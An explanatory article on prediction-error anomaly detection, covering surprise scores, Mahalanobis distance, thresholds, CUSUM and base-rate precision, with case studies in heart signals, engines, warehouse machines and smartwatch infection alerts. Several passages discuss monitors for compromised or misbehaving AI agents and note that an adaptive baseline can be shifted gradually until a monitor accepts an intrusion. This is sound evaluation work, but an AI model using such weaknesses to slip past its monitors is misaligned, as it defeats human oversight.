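# Prediction-error anomaly detection and its use for monitoring AI systems

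## How a prediction error becomes an alarm

Prediction-error anomaly detection is a method for noticing unusual behaviour in a stream of data. An engineer trains a model on records of a system working normally, has the model predict what comes next, and treats unusually large errors as a sign that something has changed. This is useful because records of failure are scarce, and the model needs only normal records, which are plentiful. Researchers developed the method for heart signals, machines, spacecraft and computer logs. In 2025 and 2026 they also applied it to language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and to AI agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling tools such as search, files or code.

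Such a monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The alarm's usefulness depends on how the score was produced, how often good behaviour crosses the same threshold, and whether unusual behaviour in the monitored system tends to be bad.

### From normal data to an error

An engineer might monitor a water pump's temperature by first collecting a few months of thermometer readings from a period when the pump ran well. The engineer then trains a sequence model on them, which forecasts the next reading from the readings so far. If the model forecasts 60 degrees during monitoring and the thermometer reads 67, the prediction error is 7 degrees.

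Whether an error of 7 is large depends on the errors the model usually makes. To judge it, the engineer has to look at the model's errors on normal readings that were not in its training data and describe how those errors are distributed. This description is the baseline. The engineer can then use it to convert the error into a novelty score, which is any number meant to rise as behaviour departs from normal. A score above a chosen threshold raises the alarm.

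Malhotra, Vig and colleagues (2015), in *Long Short Term Memory Networks for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, built their detector around a recurrent neural network, a model that retains information from earlier inputs. They trained the network on one portion of their normal data and calculated the error statistics from another. Because the network predicted several steps ahead, each reading had several forecasts, made at different earlier times, and the monitor scored their errors together.

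A prediction error compares an observation with a forecast made from earlier data. A reconstruction error, as *RATFM* (2025) defines it, compares the observation with the model's attempt to rebuild a stretch of data in which some values were masked. Most detectors for multichannel data use reconstruction, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), though forecasting may be more sensitive to values that are unusual only in context when the series changes quickly.

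### Surprise

Subtraction works for temperatures. It does not work for a computer log, where the next item might be "login" or "file deleted" and there is no distance between the two. For data like these the model outputs a probability for every possible next event, and the usual score is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to what then happened:

surprise = −ln p

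An event with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1. At probability 0.5 the surprise is 0.7, and at one in a thousand it is 6.9. The logarithm earns its place because the probabilities of successive events multiply, so their surprises add, and the surprise of a whole run is the sum over its steps. (Long runs therefore pile up more surprise than short ones, and anyone who compares runs of different lengths has to allow for it.)

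The same definition covers the thermometer. Suppose the errors on normal data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability density at an error e is

p(e) = exp(−(e − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

and its negative logarithm is

surprise = ½ · ((e − μ) / σ)² + ln(σ√(2π))

The second term does not contain e, so for a fixed baseline, Gaussian surprise is half the squared standardised error plus a constant. Ranking errors by surprise is therefore the same as ranking them by how many standard deviations they lie from the mean.

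Suppose the pump's normal errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An error of 7 is then 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. Half the square of 3.5 is 6.125, and adding the constant, about 1.61, gives a surprise of about 7.74. A perfect forecast would still score 1.61, so the error itself contributes 6.125. If the normal standard deviation were 7, the same error would be an ordinary one and contribute only 0.5.

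The constant calls for some caution because a density, unlike a probability, changes value with the unit of measurement. A surprise of 7.74 therefore has meaning only relative to the baseline that produced it. Some monitors drop the constant. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, scores each step of an AI agent using only squared standardised errors. This is safe while σ stays fixed, but if the model outputs a new σ with every forecast, the term varies and must be included.

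### Several channels at once

If the pump has a second thermometer close to the first, a warm room pushes both readings above forecast, so their errors are strongly correlated. An error of +2 on both is normal on a warm afternoon, but +2 on one and −2 on the other is strange because the two have always moved together. Scoring the channels separately cannot distinguish these cases.

The Mahalanobis distance D can. It measures distance from the baseline mean, scaled by how much each direction normally varies:

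D² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Here e is the list of errors, μ is the list of their normal means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. Suppose both thermometers have errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Then D² is about 4.2 for errors of (+2, +2) and 80 for errors of (+2, −2). With a single channel, the formula reduces to the standardised error. With any number of channels, the Gaussian surprise is ½D² plus a constant.

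Adding channels creates its own problems. On normal Gaussian data, D² averages the number of channels, so a threshold that suits two channels is far too low for forty. The covariance matrix for forty channels also contains 820 distinct quantities, and a short baseline gives poor estimates of many of them. Normal variation across the channels can also hide a fault in one. If one of forty uncorrelated channels is off by 3.5 standard deviations, D² rises from about 40 to about 51, while normal variation moves it by about 9 either way. Dubey avoids this by keeping separate scores for what the agent wrote, how confident its word choices were and which actions it took, and using the largest score to decide whether to raise an alarm.

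### Where the threshold comes from

If errors were Gaussian, the engineer could take the threshold from a statistical table. An error of at least 3.5 standard deviations in either direction would occur about once in 2,150 readings. But real errors often have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, an error that large occurs about once in 141 readings, so the threshold from the table would produce about fifteen times as many false alarms as expected.

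Davis, Raina and Jagannathan (2019), in *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection*, tested the Gaussian rule on a recurrent network's errors in forecasting road traffic and similar transport data, and found strong evidence against it. They prefer a replacement from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the tail of a distribution without assuming a shape for the rest.

A simpler remedy is to set the threshold from the data. The engineer scores a set of normal cases and puts the threshold at a chosen quantile, such as the 95th percentile. Five percent of those cases then score above it, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the calculation needs no examples of failures. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) uses this rule, with the 95th percentile of scores on the training data. But a model usually fits its training data better than new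 data, so new normal cases score higher and more than 5% of them cross the threshold. Setting the threshold on held-out normal data gives a false-alarm rate closer to 5%.

The alternative is to choose the threshold that performs best on known anomalies. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes papers in which researchers try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Malhotra and colleagues did something similar, but gave much more weight to correct alarms than to catching every anomaly. This approach is sensible when good examples of the failure exist, but people usually build novelty detectors because they lack such examples, and a threshold tuned on past faults may not work for future ones.

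Quantile thresholds also have limits. A 99th percentile estimated from 100 normal runs depends on only one or two of them. The false-alarm rate also holds only while normal behaviour stays as it was when the engineer recorded it. It matters, too, whether the engineer sets that rate per step or per run. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold and the steps are independent, 63% of healthy 100-step runs will raise at least one alarm. Dubey therefore takes the highest score in each healthy run and sets the threshold at a quantile of those maxima, so that the false-alarm budget applies per run.

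### Small shifts that persist

A threshold on individual scores catches large, sudden errors but is poor at catching small, persistent ones. For example, if a worn bearing makes a pump run 2 degrees above forecast at every reading, each error is only one standard deviation, too small to stand out.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the excess:

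S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

Here x(t) is the score at step t, such as the standardised error, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. The alarm sounds when the sum S reaches a threshold h. With the worn bearing, x is 1 at every step. If k is 0.5, S rises from 0 by 0.5 at each step and reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps.

*Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), explains the purpose of the allowance and the reset at zero. The allowance makes the sum tend to fall when the data are normal; without it, the sum would wander further and further from zero by chance. Without the reset, a long quiet spell could push the sum far below zero, and a later fault would then take longer to detect. The best allowance for catching a shift of a given size is half that shift, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

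Real readings are noisy, so the delay varies. With k at 0.5 and h at 5.07, the tables in Bourazas give an average of one false alarm per 1,000 normal steps. An approximation from the same lecture puts the mean delay for a shift of one standard deviation at about 10.5 steps. A one-sided threshold on single readings with the same false-alarm rate sits at 3.09 standard deviations and would take about 55 steps on average to detect the same shift. The single-reading threshold is faster for very large jumps, and many operators run both methods.

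An example in the lecture uses twenty standardised sample means, with a small upward shift from the eleventh onward. The largest is 2.90, so none exceeds the usual limit of 3, but the CUSUM crosses its threshold at the thirteenth. The CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the shift began, which is the step after the sum was last zero. Here that is step eight, three steps too early, which is about as precise as such estimates are in a short record.

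CUSUM also gives a reason to use a predictive model. Its standard tables assume that successive values are independent, but raw readings seldom are, since one warm minute tends to follow another. Bourazas gives a case in which a chart designed for one false alarm per 200 steps produces one every 38, because each reading is moderately correlated with the last. The usual fix is to fit a forecasting model and run the CUSUM on its errors, which are close to independent if the model is good. However, a model that forecasts from recent readings may adjust to the hot pump and start forecasting 62, after which the errors shrink and the sum stops growing.

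*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) applies a CUSUM to the errors of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Before an attack, the errors varied widely around a small mean, so the method clips extreme values to stop one harmless spike from dominating the sum. In 1,000 simulated episodes of network traffic, each with 50 harmless steps followed by 150 steps of attack, the monitor raised the alarm too early in 1.2% of episodes, missed no attack, and took 18.5 steps on average to respond. The result is good, but the test was easy because every attack began abruptly and lasted 150 steps. An early-alarm rate of 1.2% over 50 steps also works out at roughly one false alarm per 4,000 steps of ordinary traffic, which a busy network gets through quickly.

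### How often the alarm is wrong

Evaluators describe a detector with several measures, and reporting only the most favorable one can mislead. Recall is the share of true anomalies that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other as the threshold changes.

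The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes the plot in one number. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology paper, interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a monitor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal run. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

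This reading takes one anomalous run and one normal run, so it ignores how much rarer anomalous runs are. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. The monitor catches 70% of the bad runs and falsely flags 5% of the normal ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,065 | 94,935 | 100,000 |

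There are 70 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Precision is 70 divided by 5,065, or about 1.4%. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, lowering F can raise precision far more than raising recall can. Catching every bad run instead of 70% of them would raise precision to only 2%. For half the alarms to be correct at the original recall, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.07%.

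When intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector had 70% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson could find no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

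Evaluations of monitors for AI agents still do not fully account for how rare attacks can be. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies. One of the detectors they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. That detector learned from labelled attacks rather than prediction errors, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors that use prediction errors.

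They also found that the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless sessions are used in the test. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with only "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on easy normal data may therefore be a poor guide to real use that includes hard negatives.

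*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots can mislead when normal cases far outnumber anomalies, and that precision-recall plots give a better picture. Precision-recall plots help only if the test set has a realistic share of anomalies, or if the evaluator corrects for an unrealistic one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes this correction for its own detector of agent failures. In its test set, 87% of runs had failed, and precision was near or above 0.97. The expected precision drops to 0.25 at a failure rate of 5%, and to 0.06 at 1%. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

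A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the company's case, a run that raised an alarm is about fourteen times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the alarms take to check and how serious the bad runs are. At five minutes per alarm, checking all 5,065 alarms takes 422 hours and finds 70 bad runs. That may be worthwhile if the bad runs are fraudulent bank transfers, but not if they are misspelt replies.

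### Rare, changed and harmful

So far "anomaly" has meant several different things. People use a high novelty score to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

A single score can support the claim that a reading is rare, provided the baseline is accurate. If the Gaussian assumption holds, the pump's error of 7 is a one-in-2,150 reading. A pump that reports once a second will therefore produce an error of that size about every 36 minutes on average, even when it is working perfectly.

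A claim that the source has changed is about the process that generates the data, and it needs a pattern of scores to support it. One error of 7 is weak evidence, but five in a minute are strong evidence, as is a CUSUM that rises and stays high. A source can also change without producing any rare items, since a sequence can be abnormal even when each item in it is probable.

The baseline cannot show whether a change is harmful. If an engineer fits a better impeller to a pump, the pump's temperature will change permanently, and the monitor will raise the same alarm as it would for a worn bearing. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as a rule about safe temperatures, a record of past faults or an inspection of the pump.

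If the company set its threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, the 4,995 false alarms were all unusual runs, though not harmful ones. A better predictive model would not reduce their number, because that threshold flags 5% of normal runs however good the model is. But a better model can give more of the bad runs scores above the threshold. The company could then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and miss fewer bad runs than it would with the weaker model.

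A monitor can also miss a real fault. If the pump was already leaking during the months when the engineer recorded its normal behaviour, the leak is part of the baseline, and the monitor will treat a leaking pump as healthy. Axelsson noted that in computer security, if the baseline keeps learning from new data, an intruder can deliberately shift it little by little until the monitor treats the intrusion as normal.

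## Heartbeats and engines scored by a recurrent network's errors

Monitoring a heart or an engine does not change how it behaves, so both are simple test cases for the method. Malhotra and colleagues tested it on recordings of a heartbeat, a space shuttle valve, a site's power demand, and an engine with twelve sensors. Later researchers kept most of the design and argued mainly about its last step, the threshold.

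### From several forecasts to one likelihood

The forecasting model was a stacked long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is a recurrent network with several layers. Each unit has gates that control what it stores, passes on and forgets. The gates help the network use patterns that span hundreds of readings, such as the difference between weekday and weekend power demand.

Malhotra and colleagues divided their data into six sets, four normal and two containing anomalies. They trained the network on the first normal set to forecast the next several readings at every step. If it forecasts the next three readings, one per minute, it predicts the 12:03 reading at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02. When the reading arrives, the three forecasts give three errors, which form a list called the error vector. With two channels, the vector has six entries.

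They then ran the network on the second normal set and fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the error vectors by calculating their mean and covariance matrix. The covariance matters because a forecast made three minutes ahead is usually worse than one made a minute ahead, so an error of 6 may be ordinary in the oldest forecast but unusual in the newest.

The monitor uses the fitted Gaussian to compute a likelihood for each new reading, and flags the reading if the likelihood falls below a threshold. A low likelihood is equivalent to a large Mahalanobis distance. Malhotra and colleagues chose the threshold using the third normal set and the first anomalous set, and kept the remaining two sets for the final test.

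The network and the Gaussian used only normal data, but the detector still needed some labelled failures, because the researchers chose the threshold and the size of the network by their performance on known anomalies. On the engine, they tuned with three faults and tested on three different ones, which at least shows that the threshold could carry over to faults outside the tuning data.

When a driver presses the accelerator, the engine's readings jump in a way that no model could predict from past readings. Malhotra and colleagues therefore had the network forecast the control input as well. The baseline then includes the large errors that normally accompany a change in that input, so the monitor does not flag them as faults.

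### High precision and low recall

The table gives their results, with the score of a simpler recurrent network for comparison.

| Data | Precision | Recall | F0.1, LSTM | F0.1, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle valve | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Power demand | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Engine | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

F0.1 is a harmonic mean that gives precision a hundred times the weight of recall. Under the ordinary F1 score, which weights them equally, the power demand result would be 0.29 instead of 0.90. The LSTM has an advantage on the valve and power data, which have long patterns, but not on the engine data, which lack them.

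Malhotra and colleagues accepted the low recall because of how the data were labelled. Every reading in an anomalous stretch is labelled "anomalous", although many of those readings look normal. If a fault lasts 200 readings and the monitor flags 20 of them, recall is only 0.10, but the operator still gets the warning. This is a good reason not to demand high recall per reading, but an operator would want to know how many separate faults raised an alarm, which the table does not show.

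The precision figures also need care, because precision depends on how common anomalies are. The detector flagged readings in anomalous stretches more than 34 times as often as readings in normal ones. At a ratio of 34, precision would be only about 3% if one reading in 1,000 were anomalous.

The heart recording contained a single anomaly, a premature beat that began in the lower chambers. The likelihood fell sharply at that beat. One anomaly was not enough for both tuning and testing, so Malhotra and colleagues set no threshold and reported no precision or recall.

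### Thirteen heart recordings

*Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiogram Readings with Stacked LSTM Networks* (Thill, Däubener and colleagues, 2019) reported error rates on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a collection of half-hour electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which experts have labelled the beats. The researchers used the 13 recordings with 50 or fewer abnormal events, which contained 130 anomalies of six types.

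They objected to the 2015 design because an expert would have to label a new patient's recording before monitoring could begin. Instead, they trained a separate network on each patient's recording, including the abnormal beats, assuming that rare beats would have little influence. They trained each network on the first 80% of the recording and then used the detector to score all of it. Most of the scored beats were therefore in the training data, but the network's errors on the remaining 20% were only slightly larger.

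The first attempts failed because the timing of healthy heartbeats varies. The network predicted the shape of each beat well but placed the peak up to ten readings early or late, and because the peak is tall and narrow, even a small timing mistake produced a huge error. Thill and colleagues fixed this by comparing each reading with the forecast closest in value within ten readings (about 28 milliseconds) either way. The mean F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.81, and false alarms across the 13 recordings fell from 249 to 39, including a drop from 130 to none in one recording.

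With the correction and a threshold tuned separately for each patient, the detector found 92 of the 130 anomalies, a recall of 0.71, with a precision of 0.70. This recall is not comparable with the 0.10 to 0.17 of the earlier study, because Thill and colleagues counted an anomaly as found if the detector flagged any reading within a window around it. The mean F1 of 0.81 somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because four of the recordings contain exactly one anomaly, and the detector scored a perfect 1 on each with a threshold tuned using the anomaly labels.

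Thill and colleagues' detector raised 39 false alarms in six and a half hours of recordings, which is six an hour, or 144 a day for each patient. They describe the false-alarm rate as very low, which is true per reading, at less than 3 in 100,000 for every patient, but each half-hour recording has 650,000 readings.

Recall varied with the type of anomaly. The detector found 44 of 53 premature beats from the lower chambers but only 23 of 44 from the upper chambers. Seventeen of the 130 anomalies were recording artifacts that resembled heartbeats. The detector found nine of those, and the study counted them as successes, though a cardiologist would probably have called them false alarms.

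The tuned thresholds ranged from about 11 to 121, so a value that suited one patient could be useless for another. Thill and colleagues also tried to set the threshold without labels. If errors are Gaussian, squared Mahalanobis distances follow a known curve, the chi-square distribution, and one can read a threshold from it. This rule put the threshold at 11.3 for everyone. Precision fell to 0.43 and recall to 0.38, and the researchers suggested that the errors were not Gaussian enough for the rule to work. (The rule also capped the share of each recording that it could flag, which may explain why it missed more anomalies despite a threshold that was mostly lower.)

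Thill (2022), in *Machine learning and deep learning approaches for multivariate time series prediction*, repeated the experiment with the abnormal stretches removed from the training data and the thresholds tuned as before. The cleaner training data mainly reduced false alarms, which fell from 39 to 17. The detector found 89 anomalies instead of 92.

### Where the Gaussian assumption matters

The 2015 detector depends less on the assumption of Gaussian errors than it seems to. Malhotra and colleagues used the Gaussian to rank readings from ordinary to strange, and set the threshold using labelled faults. Ranking by Mahalanobis distance does not require Gaussian errors, as Thill points out. The assumption becomes dangerous when an engineer uses the Gaussian to predict how many normal readings will cross a threshold.

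Davis and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are Gaussian on seven data sets, including an ECG and a machine's temperature, and rejected it on all seven. This was partly inevitable because they tested the absolute size of each error, which is never negative, while a Gaussian always includes negative values. Thill and colleagues' ECG work in Cologne and Leiden is better evidence because they kept the errors' signs and still found tails heavy enough to distort the fit. They had to drop the top and bottom 3% of errors at each forecasting distance before fitting the Gaussian, which removed more than a fifth of the data.

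To apply the extreme value rule that Davis and colleagues prefer, the engineer picks a high starting point u, usually the 98th percentile of the errors, and looks at how far the errors above u exceed it. Under fairly weak conditions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. That distribution has a scale s and a shape γ, where a larger γ means a heavier tail. The threshold is then

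τ = u + (s/γ) · ((q·n/N)^(−γ) − 1)

where n is the number of errors, N is the number above u, and q is the share of readings that the engineer is willing to see above τ.

Suppose a pump has 10,000 recorded errors, of which 200 exceed 5 degrees, and the engineer wants one normal reading in 10,000 to raise an alarm. Then q·n/N is 0.005. With s at 1 degree and γ at 0.2, the threshold is about 14.4 degrees. With a lighter tail, where γ is close to 0, it would be about 10.3 degrees. The formula can set a threshold above every recorded error, which a simple quantile cannot do, but the result depends heavily on γ, which is estimated from only 200 errors.

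Davis and colleagues compared the two rules on eleven series from their seven data sets. The extreme value rule had the higher F1 score on seven series and tied on the other four. Its largest practical gain was on the machine's temperature, where precision rose from 0.004 to 0.10 at the same recall. This reduced the false alarms for each true alarm from about 249 to nine. On the ECG, it raised F1 only from 0.32 to 0.36, and a crude rule based on quartiles did better than both at 0.49.

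The Pareto distribution also fit less well than they suggest. They rejected a distribution only when the p-value fell below 0.001. At the more common cutoff of 0.05, they would have rejected the Pareto tail on four of the seven data sets, including the ECG and the machine. The 98th percentile may not be far enough into the tail for extreme value theory to apply.

Both approaches remain in use. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats normal errors as roughly Gaussian and expects about 0.27% of them to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, though heavier tails would raise that share. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), on engine faults, also sets the threshold a number of standard deviations above the mean error, but it treats that number as adjustable and attaches no probability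 to it, which is safer. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) starts from the 98th percentile and refines the threshold with extreme value theory.

### Many sensors on one machine

Factory machines add two problems that a better model of the error distribution's tail does not solve. A motor draws one level of current when running and another when shut down, so its errors may cluster around two values instead of one. A machine's sensors also tend to go wrong together. Alnegheimish, He and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *M2AD*, a detector they tested in Amazon warehouses.

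Their detector forecasts each sensor with an LSTM and fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves, to that sensor's normal errors. From the mixture it calculates a p-value for each new error, the probability of an error at least that extreme under normal conditions. Fisher's method, a standard statistical recipe from the 1920s, then combines the p-values of all d sensors into one score:

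S = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_d)

If the sensors are independent, S follows a chi-square distribution on normal data. If they are not, a threshold taken from that distribution can be badly wrong. In the extreme case, two thermometers always give the same reading, and both have a p-value of 0.01. S is then 18.4, and under the chi-square distribution a score at least that high has a probability of about 0.001. The true probability is 0.01, because the second thermometer adds no information, so a monitor with its threshold at that score would raise about ten times as many false alarms as its designer intended.

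Alnegheimish and colleagues instead fit a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the mean and variance of S on normal data. For the twin thermometers, S has a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, and the fitted Gamma distribution gives exactly 0.01.

They measured the contribution of each part on records from 28 internet servers, a public benchmark of a kind that has its critics.

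| Model of each sensor's errors | Threshold on the combined score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed, at four standard deviations of the error | 0.745 |
| Single Gaussian | Chi-square | 0.317 |
| Gaussian mixture | Chi-square | 0.258 |
| Single Gaussian | Gamma | 0.905 |
| Gaussian mixture | Gamma | 0.913 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the Gamma calibration. Replacing a single Gaussian with a mixture added 0.008, while using the wrong threshold on the combined score did far worse than a fixed rule with no probability model. For these servers, calibrating the final score on normal data mattered much more than describing each sensor's errors accurately.

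The warehouse trial was harder and covered 130 machines at two sites over ten months. Nobody had labelled the faults, so Alnegheimish and colleagues used technicians' work orders as a stand-in. Amazon's existing alarms were correct 19% of the time at the first site and 23% at the second. The researchers counted an alarm from their detector as correct only if it came one to seven days before a work order. By that measure, the detector had 35% precision and 17% recall at the first site, and 27% precision and 45% recall at the second. A work order shows only that a technician had to intervene, so a warning about a real defect that nobody noticed would count as false.

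It raised about one alarm per machine every two months, few enough for technicians to investigate. On the machines with suitable records, false alarms fell by a further 16.5% and 12% when the researchers gave the network data on how busy and how available each machine was. The engine's control input served a similar purpose in 2015, because a change in workload explains readings that would otherwise look like a fault.

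### Heart monitors in 2025 and 2026

*FADE* (Ruiz-Barroso, Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a close successor to the early heart detectors that uses a convolutional network instead of an LSTM. It reads four seconds of normal ECG, forecasts the next second and scores the difference. Trained on healthy people and applied directly to the MIT-BIH arrhythmia recordings, it classified 72% of samples correctly. Further training on normal beats from those recordings raised this to 85%, which again shows how much a heartbeat baseline depends on the person and the equipment. Ruiz-Barroso and colleagues set the threshold with labelled normal and abnormal samples, as Malhotra and colleagues had done ten years earlier. The adapted system still misclassified about 15% of normal samples. At that rate, scoring every second of a healthy recording would produce more than 500 false alarms an hour.

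In *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors*, Prosperino, Ma and Räth (2026) look for anomalies in a small recurrent network's weights rather than its forecast errors. They repeatedly refit the network's output layer to the latest stretch of signal and check whether the fitted weights still look normal. On one clinical recording, they detected ventricular flutter, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. *MSAD* (2025) compares twelve detectors on several collections of time series and finds that the best detector varies by collection. On the ECGs it was NormA, which compares each stretch of signal with patterns that recur in the recording.

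For known heart conditions, detectors trained on labelled examples perform far better than those that rely on prediction errors. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested a trained detector on 14,606 patients who wore a monitor for two weeks on average. It identified 98.6% of critical arrhythmias, while human technicians identified 80.3%. It produced about 12 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for the technicians. The detector of Thill and colleagues would produce about 144,000 per 1,000 patient-days. The comparison is unfair because that detector looked for single odd beats, while Johnson and colleagues counted mainly sustained, dangerous rhythms, but fairer counting is unlikely to close a gap that large.

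Recurrent networks themselves are still competitive. In *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), a modern relative of the LSTM has the best overall score on a set of standard ECG tasks. It learns general features from unlabelled recordings instead of raising alarms from its forecast errors. In *FOUND-AF* (2026), a classifier trained on labelled examples uses such ready-made features to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. With features from the best of nine models, it reaches F1 scores between 93% and 99.5% on four data sets.

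The remaining argument for a novelty detector is that it might notice a disease that nobody labelled. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*. They removed one class of heart disease from the training data, trained five kinds of novelty detector on the rest, and checked whether the missing disease received higher scores. None of the five used forecasts; most scored how badly a model reconstructed the signal or how improbable the signal was under the model. The best AUROC for each detector ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the disease. Heart attacks were among the hardest to detect, at 0.58 to 0.70. For two of the four diseases, the uncertainty of an ordinary diagnostic classifier was a better indicator than the score from any novelty detector.

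The same five kinds of detector were much better at detecting recordings too noisy to read than at detecting unfamiliar diseases. All of them scored about 0.97 or higher on this separate task.

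## Wearables and typing rhythm compared with a person's own past

The thresholds that suited the 13 heart patients in Thill and colleagues' study ranged from 11 to 121, which suggests that people differ too much to share one baseline. Smartwatch software that looks for infection and security software that recognises people by their typing therefore usually compare each person with their own past. Most of these systems use simpler scores than a neural network's errors.

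Suppose resting heart rate has a standard deviation of 8 beats per minute across healthy adults, but only 2 from night to night in one person. A rise of 6 beats is three standard deviations relative to that person's own past, but only 0.75 relative to the population. Someone whose normal rate is 50 would reach 56, which is still low for an adult, so a monitor with a population baseline would miss the change. It would also keep flagging healthy people whose hearts are naturally fast.

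A personal baseline takes time to collect and, like the leaking pump's, it hides any condition that was there from the start.

### Smartwatch alerts for infection

In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2021) sent smartwatch wearers a red or green alert every day. Between November 2020 and July 2021, they enrolled 3,318 people, of whom 2,117 received alerts.

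NightSignal, the algorithm behind the alerts, uses a rule and has no forecasting model. It averages the wearer's heart rate between midnight and 7 a.m., excluding any time spent walking, and compares the result with the median of all nights so far. In outline, the alert turns red if the average is at least four beats per minute above the median on successive nights. The researchers used nights because exercise and stress disturb the heart rate during the day. For more than 80% of participants, a week of nights gave a baseline close to the three-month baseline.

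Of the 84 infected participants with enough watch data, 67 (80%) had a red alert in the 21 days before their symptoms began, or before their positive test if they had no symptoms. The median warning came three days before symptoms. The trial was only partly live, because 50 of the 84 had tested positive before they enrolled, and the researchers ran the algorithm on their old data. Results were similar for the other 34.

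Alavi and colleagues also ran two more elaborate algorithms, which need the denser data from Fitbit watches.

| Algorithm | What it scores | Infections flagged | Infection-free days with a red alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| NightSignal | Successive nights above the wearer's median | 67 of 84 | 12.3% |
| RHRAD | Hours that are outliers against the wearer's first month | 29 of 42 | 12.2% |
| CuSum | Running sum of hourly deviations from a 28-day baseline | 29 of 40 | 16.3% |

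None of the three methods scores the errors of a trained sequence model. The simple rule did at least as well as the other two, though on Fitbit data alone it flagged 77%. With about 40 infections, the differences amount to a few people.

A false alert on 12.3% of days is about one every eight days. The average per person was lower. In a 21-day window, participants who tested negative averaged 1.30 red days and untested participants averaged 1.09, compared with 3.42 for infected participants. The pooled 12.3% gives more weight to people with long records, which may explain why it is higher.

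Only about 2% of red days fell within the detection window of a confirmed infection. The 84 infected participants averaged 3.42 such days each, or about 287 in total, while another 12,186 red days were counted as false alerts. Some of those false alerts probably came from infections that nobody tested for.

The 80% figure also needs some care, because an infection counted as flagged if there was a single red day anywhere in the 21 days. Healthy people had about one red day in the same length of time. Red days tend to come in runs of three or four, so perhaps a third of healthy three-week periods would contain at least one, and some of the 67 would have had an alert anyway. The timing is better evidence that the system responded to infection. The median alert came three days before symptoms, whereas unrelated alerts would be spread evenly over the window, with a median of 10 or 11 days before.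 The longest runs of alerts also clustered between four days before symptoms and 11 days after.

### What else turned the alert red

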